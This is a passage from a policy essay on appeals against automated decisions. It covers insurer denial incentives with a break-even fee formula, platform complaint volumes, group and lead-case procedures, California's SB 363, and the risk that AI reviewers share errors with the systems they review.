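Due process also concerns how an organisation treats people, whether or not its decisions are right. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this view, since participants valued an appeal about equally when the system made few mistakes and when it made many.

Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, noted that an American disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average and cost less than $500 to decide. On those figures, one extra percentage point of accuracy would be worth $300 a claim and would justify spending 60% more on deciding it. He thought this calculation misleading, because a wrong decision transfers money between taxpayers and claimants rather than destroying it. He judged mistakes by how serious they are. Refusing a gravely ill person does great harm, while either answer is defensible for someone on the borderline of disability.

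Mashaw thought that most cases reaching a hearing were borderline. If so, hearings did little to make decisions more accurate and mainly made the results acceptable, which an independent judge was well placed to do. On this view, greatly expanding external review would mainly add legitimacy.

Mashaw's assumption about borderline cases is doubtful where software makes the decisions. A faulty program can apply the same mistake to people whose entitlement is obvious, as Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt did. Appeals against such systems include the costly errors that he agreed were worth finding.

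The number of complaints also makes individual review difficult. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law blog, published an argument that having a human review every complaint to a social media platform would be counterproductive, and that human reviewers should work on improving the automated system. Platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Reviewing them for two minutes each would take about 1,700 full-time staff six months, and half an hour each would take about 25,000 staff. Large platforms could afford 1,700 staff, but a two-minute review by someone working through a queue is not careful and shows little respect for the person complaining. A proper reading of Lund's file is easier to justify because it would cost around $700 in a $10,500 dispute.

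### Deterring careless decisions

If denials that don't stand up cost an insurer money, it may take more care with all of them, including those that nobody appeals. Whether it does depends on the amounts. Let *c* be what the insurer saves by a wrong denial, *r* the share of wrong denials that end in reversal, and *f* the fee or penalty for each reversal. If the denial stands, the insurer keeps *c*. If not, it pays for the care after all, and pays *f* as well. Its expected gain from a wrong denial is:

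*c* − *r*(*c* + *f*)

Denying stops paying when *r*(*c* + *f*) exceeds *c*, which means that the fee must be larger than:

*c*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If there is no fee, wrong denials pay unless every one of them is reversed, because an insurer that loses an appeal pays only what it owed in the first place. The earlier estimates from Medicare Advantage records give these break-even fees for care costing $10,000:

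| Share of wrong denials reversed | Where the estimate comes from | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | Appeals in 2014–16, payment denials included | $163,000 |
| 21% | The auditors' sample from June 2019 | $38,000 |
| 35% | Appeals in 2024, if half the reversals corrected an error | $19,000 |
| 71% | Appeals in 2024, if every reversal corrected an error | $4,000 |

Real fees are far lower. A California health plan pays $726 for one doctor's review. At that fee, wrongly refusing $10,000 of care saves the plan money unless patients get more than 93% of such refusals reversed. For a $300 scan, the threshold is 29%. Review fees therefore discourage small wrong denials much more than large ones. An insurer that reverses itself on internal appeal pays no review fee, only its own staff costs.

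The formula assumes that the insurer knows which denials are wrong. Many wrong denials are careless, so the insurer would have to check denials to find them, but this changes the calculation little. If a proper check costs $50 and 13 in every 100 denials are wrong, each error found costs about $385, which raises the break-even fee in the last row of the table from about $4,000 to $4,500. The formula also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and quality scores such as Medicare's star ratings, all of which add to the cost of a reversal.

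A very high penalty would also discourage correct denials, because reviewers make mistakes. If patients appeal 20% of correct denials and reviewers wrongly reverse 30% of those, 6% of correct denials end in a penalty. With a fee of $163,000, each correct denial would then cost the insurer about $10,400 on average to save $10,000, so paying for the unnecessary care would be cheaper. Making appeals easier or automatic is safer than relying on very high penalties, because a higher *r* reduces the fee needed.

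### Exposing faults that affect many people

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that American government agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges to decisions that software makes or supports. A high rate of challenges may be a reason to redesign a system or shut it down. It also recommends that agencies tell the public about a system before adopting it, so that people can object to the design before it harms anyone.

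Evelyn Douek, a law professor who studies online speech, doubts that reviewing individual complaints is an effective way to oversee platforms. Douek (2023), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators wrongly picture platforms as courts that apply rules to one post after another, and so offer users a review of individual decisions after they are made. The decisions that matter most come earlier, such as which posts a company's software will scan and how certain the software must be before it removes one. Winning an appeal over a photograph does not change those choices. Douek therefore wants regulators to continuously oversee how platforms design and run their systems.

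Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Australia's tribunal received about one Robodebt case for every 2,000 debts. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, 964 people lost payments. At the Robodebt rate, a fault affecting that many people would have had a 38% chance of producing at least one case, and about an 8% chance of producing at least two, the minimum needed to notice a pattern. This assumes that people decide independently whether to appeal. A welfare group that told many of them about the fault would improve the odds.

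Part of this problem is poor record-keeping. If review bodies recorded the software and the rule behind each decision and pooled their results, each could spot a fault from fewer cases. A single case can also reveal a fault if somebody asks what caused it, as the auditors' question about one physiotherapy claim showed.

Douek's objection is strongest against lawmakers who treat individual appeals as a substitute for regulating the system. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for individual appeals but also requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their systems every year and pay for independent audits. Kaminski and Urban also want the right to contest alongside such measures.

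### Making one ruling count for many

When several benefit appeals raise the same question, Britain's First-tier Tribunal may choose one as the lead case and pause the rest. The ruling binds the parties to all the appeals, but anyone in a paused case has a month to ask the tribunal to exempt that case. The procedure does not help people who never appealed.

American agencies have tried similar methods. *Inside the Agency Class Action* (2016) describes class actions and other group procedures in fields including employment discrimination and health care. In 2018 the court that hears appeals from the Board of Veterans' Appeals agreed for the first time to hear class actions over system-wide problems, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In 2022 a higher court ruled that such a class could not include veterans who had not yet received a decision from the board. This excluded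 most of the people a class action might have helped.

Lead cases can also be unfair to the people they bind. In a dispute between ticket buyers and Ticketmaster, the company's arbitration rules let the outcomes of three cases govern the claims of customers who had no notice of those cases and could not take part in them. A court refused to enforce the rules, partly for this reason (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

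Lawmakers could avoid this unfairness by binding only the organisation. If one patient won, the insurer would have to apply the ruling to similar patients, but a loss would not affect anyone else's appeal. One mistaken ruling could then be very expensive. If reviewers reverse 30% of correct denials, the chance that at least one of three patients with weak cases wins is 66%. A panel should therefore have to confirm a single doctor's ruling before it applies to others.

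The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) is an ombudsman that handles complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms. When a complaint suggests a fault that probably affects other customers, AFCA takes it up with the firm, seeks a remedy for those customers and reports the issue to the regulator. A customer who never complained can therefore get a refund. AFCA's formal rulings still cover only the individual complaint, so remedies for other customers depend on the firm's cooperation and the regulator's willingness to act. AFCA also needs at least one complaint that reveals the fault.

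This arrangement would suit American external review quite well. An IRO that handles cases from several insurers could refer suspected faults to the state regulator, which can demand an insurer's records. It would work best where the state assigns cases to IROs, because an IRO that insurers hire, like Lund's, might be reluctant to report them.

California's SB 363 would have fined health insurers that lost more than half of their cases before the state's reviewers in a year. KFF Health News reported that, as originally proposed, an insurer would have paid $50,000 for the case that took it over the threshold, between $100,000 and $400,000 for the next, and $1 million for each one after that. In 2023, 72% of appeals to the state's managed care regulator ended in a reversal. Keith Humphreys, a health policy professor at Stanford, told KFF Health News that existing penalties were small enough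 for insurers to treat as a cost of doing business. The formula above supports his point.

One weakness of the bill was that its fines depended on the percentage of reviews an insurer lost, not the number. An insurer that lost 6 of 10 reviews would have paid a fine, while one that lost 490 of 1,000 would not. Insurers could also have stayed below the threshold by conceding strong cases before review, which would have helped those patients but not the ones who never appealed. The bill's reporting rules might have been more useful than its fines. The California Hospital Association's *SB 363 Assembly Health Committee Support Letter* argued that regulators could not identify system-wide problems without fuller reports, though hospitals also gain when insurers deny less care.

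The California Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 8 in May 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB363* (2025) records a unanimous vote in the Assembly's health committee that July. It then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The bill was "held in committee" on 13 August 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Assembly Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026). That ended its chances for the session, because the deadline for passing legislation was 31 August. The committee decides such bills in rapid votes without debate (Woolfolk, *Home insurance, AI and designer pets*), so there is no public argument against the bill to weigh.

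A regulator could send reviewers a random sample of denials that nobody contested. If a fault affects one denial in 100, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The sample would also let the regulator estimate the error rate. At $726 a file, it would cost about $218,000 for each insurer, which a large insurer could easily pay each year.

The failure at the Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests that an outside body should choose the files to check and publish the results, and that the score should not affect its budget. Sampling also misses some errors that appeals find, because patients who did not appeal have not sent in new evidence.

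**Reopening similar cases.** The most direct systemic remedy is for the organisation to find everyone affected by the same mistake and decide their cases again. This requires the reviewer to say what went wrong. If Lund won because of new notes, no other patient's case needs reopening. If he won because the threshold of 0.50 was too strict for hip patients, every hip patient who scored below it may have a claim. The organisation must also be able to identify those patients. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep records of each version of a system, so that they can reproduce a result from the same inputs when someone challenges it.

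Governments are reluctant to correct old decisions because of the cost. In Britain, when the Upper Tribunal or a higher court rules that officials have misread benefits law, other claimants who were refused and did not appeal are generally paid only from the date of the ruling. This rule protects public funds from unexpected bills, but it also means that a department saves money if the first successful appeal comes late. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right could lead to an earlier first challenge by letting an organisation act before any individual has completed an appeal.

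### AI as the outside reviewer

Review bodies already use AI to check drafts and summarise documents. An AI system that decided cases could end the shortage of reviewers. Current models can read a claim file, compare it with the plan's terms and write a reasoned ruling for far less than a doctor's fee. They could review every denial, including the great majority that nobody appeals. If they were accurate, *r* in the formula would rise enough for modest fees to make wrong denials unprofitable.

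Independence is harder to secure than capacity, because a review company with no financial tie to an insurer may still use the same model, or one trained on the same past decisions. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims and an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors at random, 20 mistakes would go uncorrected. But 60 of the 100 might come from a flaw in training data that both systems share, such as records in which insurers routinely cut off care too early for patients who live alone. The reviewer may then miss all 60, along with 8 of the other 40, and leave 68 mistakes uncorrected.

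The two systems would also agree more often in the second case, and an observer might take this as proof that the insurer's decisions were sound. Agreement between a first decision and a review is reassuring only if the reviewer could have found a mistake.

Buying the reviewer's model from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The questions were not insurance claims, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to claims decisions. The findings do suggest that better models will not automatically make more independent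 errors.

Regulators could test for this by giving the AI reviewer denials that a panel of doctors had already found wrong without seeing either system's output. The share of these denials it overturned would show how often it catches the insurer's mistakes. Regulators would have to repeat the test whenever either side changed its model, so they would need to know which models both were using. Insurers and review companies do not currently have to publish that.

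A safer arrangement would let software reverse denials but allow only a person to uphold them. Patients could only gain from the AI's involvement, and doctors would spend their time on the remaining cases. Insurers would pay for mistaken reversals, and some people would write appeals to exploit the model's weaknesses, perhaps with another model's help. Having doctors check a random sample of reversals would limit both problems. Doctors would still have to read every case the software did not reverse, so the arrangement could not cover all 85 million claims that HealthCare.gov insurers refuse in a year, but it could let the existing reviewers handle many more cases.

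Firms might use contracts to introduce fully automated review without any such safeguard. Their terms could require customers to accept an AI's ruling as final, much as firms already require arbitration. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, a 2021 book chapter, argues for limits on this use of contracts. The limits would matter most for someone like Lund, who cannot negotiate the terms of his health plan and would learn what he had agreed to only after a refusal.
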